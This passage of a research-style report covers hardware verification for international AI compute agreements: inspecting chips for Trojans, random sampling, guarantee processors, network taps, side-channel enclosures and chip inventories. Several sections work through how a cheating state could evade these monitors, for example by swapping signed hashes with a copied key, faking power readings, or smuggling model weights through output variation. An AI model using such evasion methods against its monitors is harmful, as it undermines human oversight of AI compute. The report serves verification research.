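| Leaks by radio, power use or secret command | No | An antenna, or added or altered circuits |
| Stops working | They show that it stopped, but not why | Whether the fault was deliberate |
| Reports false measurements | No | Whether the measuring circuit follows the design |

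Caliptra goes inside the AI processor. It has 96 kilobytes of permanent code and two working memories of 256 kilobytes each, which take up a tiny part of a modern processor. True2F would keep the key in the chip and put only the checker outside. The three chips in a Myst group have to come from different foundries, so the group can't be on the same piece of silicon as the processor and would have to sit next to it or elsewhere in the building.

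The signing group would then sign whatever it received, whether from a rigged processor or from a laptop the Prover had connected in its place. To tell a processor from a laptop electronically, the group would need the processor to prove its identity, which would require another secret key inside the processor.

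## Inspecting chips for hidden changes

Two rival states would learn very little from reading the keys out of a few chips, because a key that the manufacturer has copied or can predict looks like any other. They would learn more by inspecting the circuit that generates and protects the key, because it is the same in every chip that the foundry makes from one set of masks, and most ways of tampering with it change the pattern of transistors or wires.

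Inspectors who could see the whole circuit could check that a real noise source feeds the fuses, that a supposed PUF isn't a keyed function with a stored seed, and that no wire carrying the key leads to a forgotten test connection. They would also have to read the permanent start-up code. Malicious firmware can hide its own changes when it measures itself, so Baker and colleagues suggest imaging the memory that holds the first piece of that code.

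Even if a chip's circuit has no hidden changes, a factory computer may have generated its key and kept a copy. Inspecting the circuit is therefore most useful for chips that generate their own keys.

### Taking a chip apart

The most thorough way to inspect a chip destroys it. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware, describe the usual procedure:

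1. Technicians dissolve the chip's plastic package with acid, or mill off the lid if it is metal.
2. They often sacrifice one chip by cutting straight through it, to learn how thick each layer is and what it consists of.
3. They remove the layers of another chip one at a time with chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions. This is called delayering. The surface has to stay flat, and the technicians have to stop before they damage the next layer.
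4. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can show details far too small for light. The microscope sees only a small area at once, so software joins thousands of overlapping pictures and lines up the layers.
5. Software identifies the transistors, the wires and the vias, which are tiny vertical connections between layers. From these it works out the netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and how they connect. (Engineers used to do this by crawling over printed pictures.)

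The inspectors then compare the pictures with the layout that both states have agreed on. A difference would suggest that somebody changed the chip at the foundry or the files on their way there. Next, they check that the layout implements the design by comparing the netlist with the designer's own. Baker and colleagues mention another method, rerunning the software that turned the design into a layout. But this can take 20,000 or more processor cores, and the software may not give the same result twice.

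If the states don't trust the designer, somebody also has to read the design, in case it contains a back door.

Few laboratories can do all this, because the equipment costs millions of dollars. The published results are also hard to reproduce. Karadağ and colleagues tried all 30 sets of tools and data they found with the papers, and could reproduce the main results for only seven. That is a particular problem for two states that would each want to repeat the other's inspection.

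### Forty planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this procedure on four real chips, each from a different generation. Engineers name generations after a nominal size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, which have smaller transistors.

One team planted the changes, and a second team looked for them without knowing where they were. The first team couldn't add a Trojan to a finished chip, so it altered the design files, which created the same kind of mismatch. In each file, it changed ten "standard cells", which are ready-made groups of transistors that perform a simple operation, such as combining two signals. In four places, the altered file showed only filler where the chip had a working cell, and in the other six it showed a different cell from the one on the chip.

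To save time, the researchers reached each chip's cells by removing silicon from the underside instead of removing every layer from the top. This method doesn't show the wiring above the cells, so it would miss a Trojan that changed only that wiring.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
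| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time at the microscope | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. They also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check each one. Dirt caused some of them, and on the 28-nanometre chip a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

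This is a good result for inspectors who suspect the foundry and trust the designer, as the experiment assumed. But the first team placed its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see. The newest of the four generations is also far behind the H100's nominally 4-nanometre process.

### Gates that look alike

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same pictures to find out why the newest chip had been harder to inspect. They compared the positions of the vias rather than whole pictures of cells, and combined about 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise.

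Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first search had missed. It cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. On the 65-nanometre chip, it raised them from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misidentified bright spots in the pictures as vias.

But the researchers also found pairs of cells that do different things and have the same pattern of vias, five at 28 nanometres and one each at 40 and 90. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes on a signal unchanged, and an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The pair at 40 nanometres is a cell that always holds a wire at 1 and one that always holds it at 0. An attacker who swapped those two might be able to leave a test connection permanently open.

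Dorschel and colleagues designed a Trojan for a small open-source processor to show how much damage such a swap can do. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory, where a chip may hold its keys. They did not manufacture the altered processor. The Trojan was also easy to notice in use, since any program could read protected memory. A version that stayed hidden until triggered would need more changes.

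The designer can leave look-alike cells out of the chip so that an attacker can't swap one for another unnoticed. Avoiding nine types of cell in the 28-nanometre processor increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Two states that commissioned a security chip together could require this, but it can't help with processors already in data centres.

Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alikes to become more common in newer generations, because smaller cells have more regular patterns. They had only one set of cells from each generation, so this is still a conjecture. Special microscope methods could distinguish some look-alikes and even reveal changes to a transistor's dopants, but they are expensive and hard to apply evenly across a whole chip.

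Design precautions have limits too. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers tried to protect layouts for 7-nanometre chips from three attackers. Even the best-optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

### Looking through the back of a chip

An inspector who destroys a chip to examine it learns nothing directly about the chips running in the data centre. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) proposes a way to inspect the chip that is in use, even after it is soldered to a circuit board.

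Silicon blocks visible light, but infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nanometres passes through it. Ordinary digital cameras can detect some of that light without their infrared-blocking filter. The inspector shines an infrared lamp on the bare back of the chip, and the light travels through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layer of metal and returns to the camera. The package must leave the back of the chip exposed, as many modern ones do, and the inspector must first remove any cooling equipment.

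The wavelength limits the detail to about one thousandth of a millimetre. On a 28-nanometre chip, a single logic gate is about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre tall, so the camera can't show it clearly. The camera can still show the number and size of the memory blocks and the location of the other main parts.

Huang wants to combine these pictures with self-tests. A Trojan can pass a self-test by storing or computing the answers an unmodified chip would give, but this takes extra circuitry. If the designers make the test complicated enough, the extra circuitry becomes large enough to show up in the pictures. The idea is sensible, but the chip needs a self-test built for this purpose, and Huang has only roughly estimated how complicated the test must be.

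Huang has since applied infrared imaging to a newer chip, the 22-nanometre Baochip-1x, whose maker packaged it for this kind of inspection and published part of its design. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) explains that somebody could hide several kilobytes of extra memory in a chip like this without noticeably changing its size or power use. Software wouldn't find memory that stayed off until it received a secret code. Infrared pictures rule out a hidden block of that size, because even the smallest block is much larger than the finest detail the camera can resolve.

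The pictures can't rule out a few dozen extra bytes, enough to store a copy of a cryptographic key, added as one more row in an existing block. Huang puts the odds at about even that an infrared scan would reveal a row customised at the foundry, though he thinks it would probably be detectable at 22 nanometres. The attacker would also need circuits to hide the row and use its contents, which makes the attack expensive.

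A manufacturer that only wants to predict keys may need even less room on the chip. It has to store a 32-byte master secret, but it might be able to calculate the keys with the chip's existing encryption circuit. IRIS is therefore better at finding a large hidden function than at showing that a key is random.

X-rays can show much more. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) describes three-dimensional pictures that show individual transistors in a commercial chip. But the researchers used an ion beam to cut out a sample less than 5 thousandths of a millimetre wide, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. A processor the size of the H100, about 800 square millimetres, would yield more than 30 million such pieces.

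Researchers can image larger samples at lower resolution. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes how researchers used the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, to scan a chip made with 16-nanometre technology. Even after 2,000 scans, some details of the layers remained ambiguous. Because the accelerator is the size of a large building, the chip has to travel to it and back, and Huang points out that somebody could swap it on the way. Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory is much less precise. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), the chip industry has no good way to take quick, non-destructive pictures in its own laboratories at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.

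### The dispute over leading-edge chips

Harack and colleagues conclude that even a state with extensive resources probably can't show that a finished leading-edge chip is honest without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. They add that there is no known way to prove two chips identical, so a state that takes dozens of chips apart still can't be sure about the rest. In their view, inspectors can reliably check only much simpler chips with larger features.

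Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, although they call delayering a chip, scanning it and checking its circuit technically ambitious. They propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of chips. To speed up the work, they suggest delayering many copies of the chip at once, stopping at a different layer in each. Inspectors could also use many microscopes or electron beams on the same layer, or photograph only the part of the chip that handles security.

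These shortcuts matter because photographing a whole chip is slow. The 28-nanometre experiment took about 37 hours of microscope time per square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph one layer of an H100, whose smaller features would also require more detailed pictures. A hundred microscopes could finish the layer in less than two weeks. If the security circuits covered only one square millimetre, a single microscope could photograph each layer of them in a day and a half.

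The last shortcut saves the most time but depends on how the chip is designed. Baker and colleagues note that NVIDIA's AI processors handle security on a more general processor, not on a part reserved for it. Inspectors who looked only at a security block could also miss a circuit elsewhere that reads the key from the wires carrying it, or one that feeds the block false measurements. They would at least have to trace every connection into and out of the block. Baker and colleagues also warn that a root of trust based on an open design could be a decoy that isn't properly connected to the rest of the chip.

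Splitting the layers among different copies works well if every chip has the same Trojan, but not if only some do. Suppose each chip has 100 layers, 1% of the chips contain a Trojan, and the Trojan is visible in only one layer. If the inspectors look at just one layer of each chip they destroy, the chance that a given chip reveals the Trojan is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. After destroying 300 chips, they would have only about a 3% chance of having seen it.

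Neither position offers a way to prove that a particular installed chip has no hidden changes, and Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection could be a serious obstacle to a cheater who needs many altered chips. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a Verifier could manage with less than proof. The published tests can't settle this, since none has searched an entire leading-edge processor for Trojans. Karadağ and colleagues report that academic research is falling further behind modern chips. An intelligence agency may be able to do more than the published research shows, but it would have to reveal some of its methods to convince a rival.

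The designer would also have to disclose the layout. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may harm the designer less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' chip technology, but NVIDIA might not accept that argument.

### How many chips to destroy

Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips and that the inspectors can recognise any altered chip they take apart. If they choose at random, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

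chance = 1 − (1 − share altered)ⁿ

where n is the number of chips they destroy. If 1% of the chips are altered and the inspectors destroy 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only ten chips are altered, it falls to about 3%.

| Altered chips among 100,000 | Chance of catching one by destroying 300 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
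| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

At $30,000 each, 300 chips cost $9 million, which is little for a data centre with $3 billion worth of chips. Destroying 25,900 chips would cost more than $770 million and leave the owner with a much smaller data centre.

Detection also depends on how well the inspectors examine each chip. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they take apart, the 95% falls to 78%. If the Trojan uses cells that look identical to unaltered ones under their microscope, destroying more chips doesn't help.

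Altering only ten chips is difficult for a foundry because a change to the masks appears in every chip made with them, and taking apart a single chip could then expose it. To alter just a few, the foundry needs a second set of masks or a way to modify finished chips one by one, and it has to get the altered chips to the right place. It could instead put a hidden function in every chip and switch it on in only a few, but inspectors could still find the circuit in any chip they sampled.

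The sample must also be random. Inspectors should choose from the chips already in the racks, and neither the Prover nor the manufacturer should know the choice in advance. If the Prover can supply the samples from a storeroom, it will supply chips without hidden changes.

Whether a few altered chips matter depends on their intended use. A Prover that plans to train a forbidden model on altered chips needs thousands of them. If it alters 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who can recognise the alteration have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip by destroying 29 chosen at random.

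A spy may need only one altered chip. Harack and colleagues give the example of one that lets an outsider into a group of AI chips behind a shared security barrier. The outsider could then read large amounts of sensitive data that the chips exchange unencrypted. A Verifier that wants to invent evidence of a breach also needs only one chip with a key it can predict. Random sampling therefore protects the Verifier from large-scale cheating much better than it protects the Prover from spying or a false accusation.

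### Old processors and a random choice

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with a much smaller machine. They can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurements would reveal secrets about its design, so they need a device that takes the measurements and shows only whether the object passes. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that it will pass a fake.

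*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion. Its features are about 8 thousandths of a millimetre wide, several times larger than the smallest details Huang's infrared camera can show. Hobbyists have photographed the chip and reconstructed its circuit.

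The processor's age is also an advantage, because nobody designing a chip for cheap computers in 1975 had a reason to hide a function for cheating at warhead inspections decades later. This applies only to chips made in that period. A state could make a rigged copy today, but inspectors can look for one with an ordinary microscope.

An AI processor can't be this simple, but a separate device that only checks or signs messages could be, if the two states accept that it will be slow.

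With a simple device, the two sides can also make good use of random selection, as in the proposals for the seismic stations. The inspectors choose one unit from the host's batch to measure the warhead and others to take apart. The host keeps the unit that measured the warhead because it may contain secrets, so the inspectors can learn about it only from the others.

Suppose the host supplies 20 units, and the inspectors use one and take apart five of the others. To cheat, the host needs the unit in use to be rigged and all five of the dismantled ones to be clean. Rigging more units makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The host's best plan is to rig three, which works about 8% of the time:

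3/20 × (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ≈ 0.08

If the inspectors take apart ten units instead of five, the host does best by rigging one or two, and succeeds about 5% of the time. Taking apart all 19 other units wouldn't lower that rate, so the inspectors would have to ask for a larger batch to reduce the risk further.

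## Verification arrangements that depend less on a secret key

If two states can't trust an AI processor, they can leave it unchanged and monitor it with simpler devices that they have built or inspected themselves. Many of these devices still need a key to sign their records, and someone could copy that key too. But the states can choose who makes each device, and they can compare its records with those of other devices or with evidence that needs no key, such as a seal that an inspector examines in person.

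### A security processor beside the AI chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks what the chip does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes the proposal most fully.

In their strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip pass through a gate called an interlock. The guarantee processor reads the data there, checks them against rules that both states have approved, and signs a certificate if the chip has complied. The chip's owner can show the certificate without revealing the AI model. The guarantee processor can also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations, in case the chip misreports them. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor about as fast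 as one of the 192 main computing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip.

One rule might limit how many operations go into training a model. To avoid counting operations twice, each interlock keeps a separate count for every chip and sends the whole list along with the data. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The list gives the correct total of 3,000. If each interlock kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

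The guarantee processor needs a private key to sign its certificates, so flexHEG still depends on a secret key, though one held in a smaller chip. A Prover with a copy of the key could certify a forbidden training run as permitted. The enclosure is meant to prevent theft of the key. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), any attempt to open it would trigger a mechanism that wipes the key. Petrie and Aarne also suggest deriving the key from a PUF in the enclosure's wall, such as a conducting mesh whose electrical properties would change if someone drilled through it. Neither measure helps if the maker copied the key before the chip was in use.

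A small chip with a published design is easier to inspect than an AI processor, and the states can buy it from several suppliers. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers. The processors run the same program and follow the majority if their results differ. If a certificate needs two of the three signatures, one copied key isn't enough to forge it. But someone might use a single rigged processor to sabotage the AI chip.

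The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention did much less than this. It took detailed measurements of a chip's power use.

### Recording what leaves the data centre

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, so it can record what a data centre sends and receives without any help from the AI chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that contains such taps. It would work like this:

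1. Every cable between the AI chips and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header where the Prover could hide a message. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. The Prover stores the contents.
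4. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the Prover must enter the matching data into a separate group of computers, cut off from the outside.
5. Those computers check the data against the hashes and run the declared AI model again to see whether it gives the same output. They release only the result.

The Verifier can catch fairly rare cheating this way. If the Prover has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

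The tap doesn't need a secret key to compute hashes. It needs one only if somebody could replace the hashes on their way to the Verifier. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya suggests having the taps sign their records for a similar reason, to stop the Prover from dropping some of them.

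A copied key would do more damage in the computers that repeat the work, because one forged verdict could replace a whole audit. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both states can physically secure, and Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both states have verified, possibly on neutral ground. If such a cluster signed its verdicts with a single key, the maker of the signing device might be able to forge them.

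Power sensors provide a rougher check. The states use the readings to estimate how much work the chips did and compare it with the work the Prover declared. The Verifier would probably want to supply the sensors. Sensors that send their readings to another country also need keys, and a Prover with a copy of those keys could make busy chips look idle. Baker and colleagues say the method still has unsolved technical problems, including how to predict the power that a given AI program should use.

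Another test measures how quickly a machine returns data from its memory. The Verifier fills the memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces. If the Prover has kept a hidden AI model there, some of the random data won't fit, and the machine has to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that reading a machine's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. A Prover can't shorten this delay with a copied key, but researchers haven't yet shown that they can measure it reliably across a data centre's network.

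The biggest leak in the gateway design is the AI model's own output. Because of small rounding differences, repeating a run doesn't always produce exactly the same words, so the checkers have to tolerate some variation, and the Prover can hide data in it. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). In the worst case, 200,000 processors each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results every time would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published code for this.

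### One device from each state

Neither state needs to trust the other's processors in this gateway. When both states need to see the same data, they use a fibre splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light from one cable between two others. A splitter has no circuits that could hide a function, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

The Verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. This processor might send out the Prover's secrets instead, so a splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything it sends. The Prover computes the same hashes from its own data and compares them. The processor could still hide a signal in the timing or colour of the light, so the Prover's equipment receives each hash and sends it on with a different laser. A second splitter lets the Verifier check that the Prover hasn't changed anything.

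The gateway also needs random numbers for the packet headers. Either state could hide messages in numbers it chose alone, so the two states' devices generate them jointly, using the same kind of commitments as when several parties make a key together.

For the audits, Cankaya wants at least three groups of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts agree. If the verdicts differ, the third party's result helps investigators decide which side's computer to examine first. A majority vote, as in flexHEG, would settle disputes faster but would let any two of the three parties overrule the other.

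A mismatch doesn't prove that anybody cheated, since a fault or a cosmic ray can change a bit. The Verifier can also make its computer produce mismatches on purpose, each of which gives the Verifier one bit of information about the secret data. Cankaya suggests that the states agree in advance on how many mismatches to tolerate.

Paired devices depend less on secret keys than a single tap does. While both are on the same cable in the same room, the cable shows where the data came from. If somebody in another country needs to trust the record, each device can sign it with its own key, as in Simmons's system of separate boxes. A maker that had copied one key would then also need the other state's key to forge a record.

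### Enclosures, seals, cameras and inspectors

A tap is useless if the Prover can send data around it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) lists the possible routes, including radio, power cables, cooling water and vibrations in the server racks. In one experiment, researchers used sound to send more than 17 million bits a second through 63.5 millimetres of steel.

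MIRI proposes putting groups of racks in sheet-metal enclosures with filters on the power cables, and adding jammers, sensors and surprise inspections. These measures are meant to limit leaks to a few thousand bits a second, since stopping every bit would cost far more. At 5,000 bits a second, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. MIRI expects the parts to cost less than 1% of the price of the AI hardware, but this estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has tested the whole system against a determined state.

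Like these barriers, some seals work without a secret key. MIRI suggests casting parts in clear resin with reflective particles, which inspectors can check in the same way as glitter glue on a chip. However, Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken.

Cameras depend on a secret key if the Verifier watches them from abroad. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk about extending attestation to a whole data centre, proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. Such a camera would have to sign its video, and a Prover with a copy of its key could sign a video of an empty corridor while technicians moved the cables. Guards who watch the screens inside the building don't need the signature, as long as they know the screens are wired to the real cameras.

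Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if the states let them in, and that such access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspection would be a large job. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 processors has about 96 hardware failures a day, so technicians would have to open enclosures constantly, and each repair would be a chance to tamper. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare chips inside each enclosure so that it can stay closed after a few failures.

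### A list of every chip

Guarding a declared data centre well doesn't stop the Prover from training a forbidden model in an undeclared one. To notice missing chips, inspectors need to know how many exist. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* proposes getting this information from the foundry.

The foundry typically burns an identification number into a chip's fuses while the chip is still part of the wafer. The number usually records the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it. An inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Changing it to another chosen number would require rebuilding part of the circuit.

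Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a fingerprint of all these numbers without publishing the numbers themselves. For four chips, it would be

fingerprint = H(H(ID₁, ID₂), H(ID₃, ID₄))

where H is a hash. If somebody later deleted the third chip from TSMC's records, the fingerprint would no longer match. Inspectors with permission to see the full list could check it against the published value and look for chips that nobody had declared. The proposal would also make it harder for an employee to help smugglers by deleting chips from the database. In December 2025, American authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips to China.

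The list contains no secret key that anyone could copy. But an identification number, like any serial number, proves little when sent in a message, so an inspector has to read it from the chip itself.

The proposal assumes that TSMC has kept such records. Cankaya considers this almost certain because the numbers are an industry standard, but cites no confirmation from TSMC. The proposal also assumes that the records were true when TSMC made the fingerprint. Cankaya finds it far-fetched that a government would have pressed TSMC to make unrecorded chips before it had a reason to hide them. This argument is good for chips made years ago but much weaker for chips made after treaty talks begin. TSMC's list would also leave out chips from other foundries, including Chinese ones.

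### If the maker of a tap kept its key

Suppose a tap records the traffic of a data centre with 10,000 Blackwell chips, signs hashes of that traffic, and sends them over an ordinary network to the Verifier abroad. Suppose also that the tap's maker has secretly kept a copy of the signing key.

**The maker works for the Prover's government.** Suppose the data centre uses 9,500 chips to train a forbidden model and 500 to run an approved one. The tap correctly hashes all the traffic. Outside the building, the government intercepts the hashes, replaces them with hashes of the approved traffic alone, and signs these with the copied key. The Verifier finds every signature valid. If the Verifier challenges a hash, the Prover hands over approved traffic that matches it, and repeating the run gives the right output.

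The forgery's weakness is that the Prover must account for the other 9,500 chips. It can't invent work for them, because invented output would fail when the checkers reran the model. If it claims they were idle, a power sensor could show otherwise. Each chip can use up to 1,200 watts, so the hall might draw 12 megawatts, while 500 busy chips would account for only 0.6 megawatts, plus whatever the idle ones use. To hide the difference, the Prover would have to fake the power readings too. It could instead produce the missing output on undeclared chips elsewhere, but it would need thousands of them.

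**If the maker works for the Verifier's government**, forgery is much easier, because the Verifier doesn't have to invent a forbidden program. It signs 32 random bytes with the copied key, adds them to the record, and demands the data they were supposedly computed from. No such data exist, and under Cankaya's rules, a Prover that can't produce the data has failed the check.

| Arrangement | Would it expose false proof of compliance? | Would it expose false proof of a breach? |
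|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processors beside the chips | Yes, if the Prover doesn't have their keys | Perhaps, if they log all traffic and other states trust their makers |
| Power sensors and repeated runs | Yes, if the Prover claims that busy chips were idle | No, because there is nothing to run again |
| A second recording device | Yes, if the Prover can't forge its record as well | It would show a mismatch, and a third device could show who was lying |
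| Enclosures, seals, cameras and inspectors | No, if the Prover swaps the hashes outside the building | No, because nothing in the building has changed |
| An inventory of chips | Only if the Prover used undeclared chips | No |

The second device is the best protection against both forgeries. If the Verifier makes a false accusation using an invented hash, the Prover's device, which keeps a copy of every hash that left the building, will have no record of it. The Verifier could reply that the Prover deleted the record. But if a third state's device on the same cable didn't record the hash either, other governments would have good reason to believe the Prover.

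The Verifier could also protect itself from the first forgery by keeping its own receiver in the building, connected to the tap by a guarded cable, so that it wouldn't need the tap's signature. That wouldn't protect the Prover from a false accusation.

Once the states discover that the key was copied, they can replace the tap without removing the 10,000 AI chips from their racks. But they can't easily repair the old records, because any hash that only this tap signed may be false.

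### Inside the chip or outside it

Features built into an AI chip have access to the most information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists what such features might report, including the amount of computing, the data and training techniques used, and which chips are connected. Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Signals that stay inside a chip are also harder to alter than signals on a cable. In an essay for the think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding guarantee processors directly to AI chips, because they think a system not grounded in hardware would be too easy to tamper with.

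The states would need the chip designer's help and several years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the features to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of up to 7.9 years. The states would then still have to trust the company that built the features or find a way to inspect them.

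Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers largely give up on making AI chips that two rival states can both trust. An external device can be simple because it doesn't have to run AI models, and each state can get its own from a supplier it trusts. But the device can monitor only what reaches it, so a tap at the edge of a data centre can't detect a forbidden computation whose result is a single word. Cankaya and colleagues accept that such a result could get out.

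Petrie and Aarne see the network card, which connects a group of AI chips to the rest of the data centre, as a compromise. The card handles traffic between machines and can read the chips' memory, and it doesn't have to come from the company that makes the AI chips. Amazon, for example, already uses its own cards with NVIDIA's chips. A sophisticated Prover might still be able to feed the card false memory readings.

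External devices are more realistic for chips already in data centres, especially for a state that fears its rival's chip makers. The case for built-in features is stronger if an agreement has to cover small, secret computations, or if the states can wait for a new generation of chips.

### From paper to hardware

Most of this technology is still at the design stage. Cankaya and colleagues tested part of their gateway in a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, but not for use by two rival states checking each other. Cankaya's team still has to build a hardware demonstration, which it expects to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying network taps and has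 run its first memory-wiping tests.

Philanthropists have paid for some of the early work. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for flexHEG research with money from Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for work that included designs and prototypes.

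A finished system would cost more. Ammann and Dalrymple ask for about $30 million over three years, which they think would produce a mature prototype that industry could develop further. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working flexHEG system would cost $10 million to $100 million, and think the first ones could be in use within two to four years if they fit easily into existing machines. At $30,000 each, $100 million would buy only about 3,300 H100s.

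In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a state could probably get around both built-in and external devices until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.
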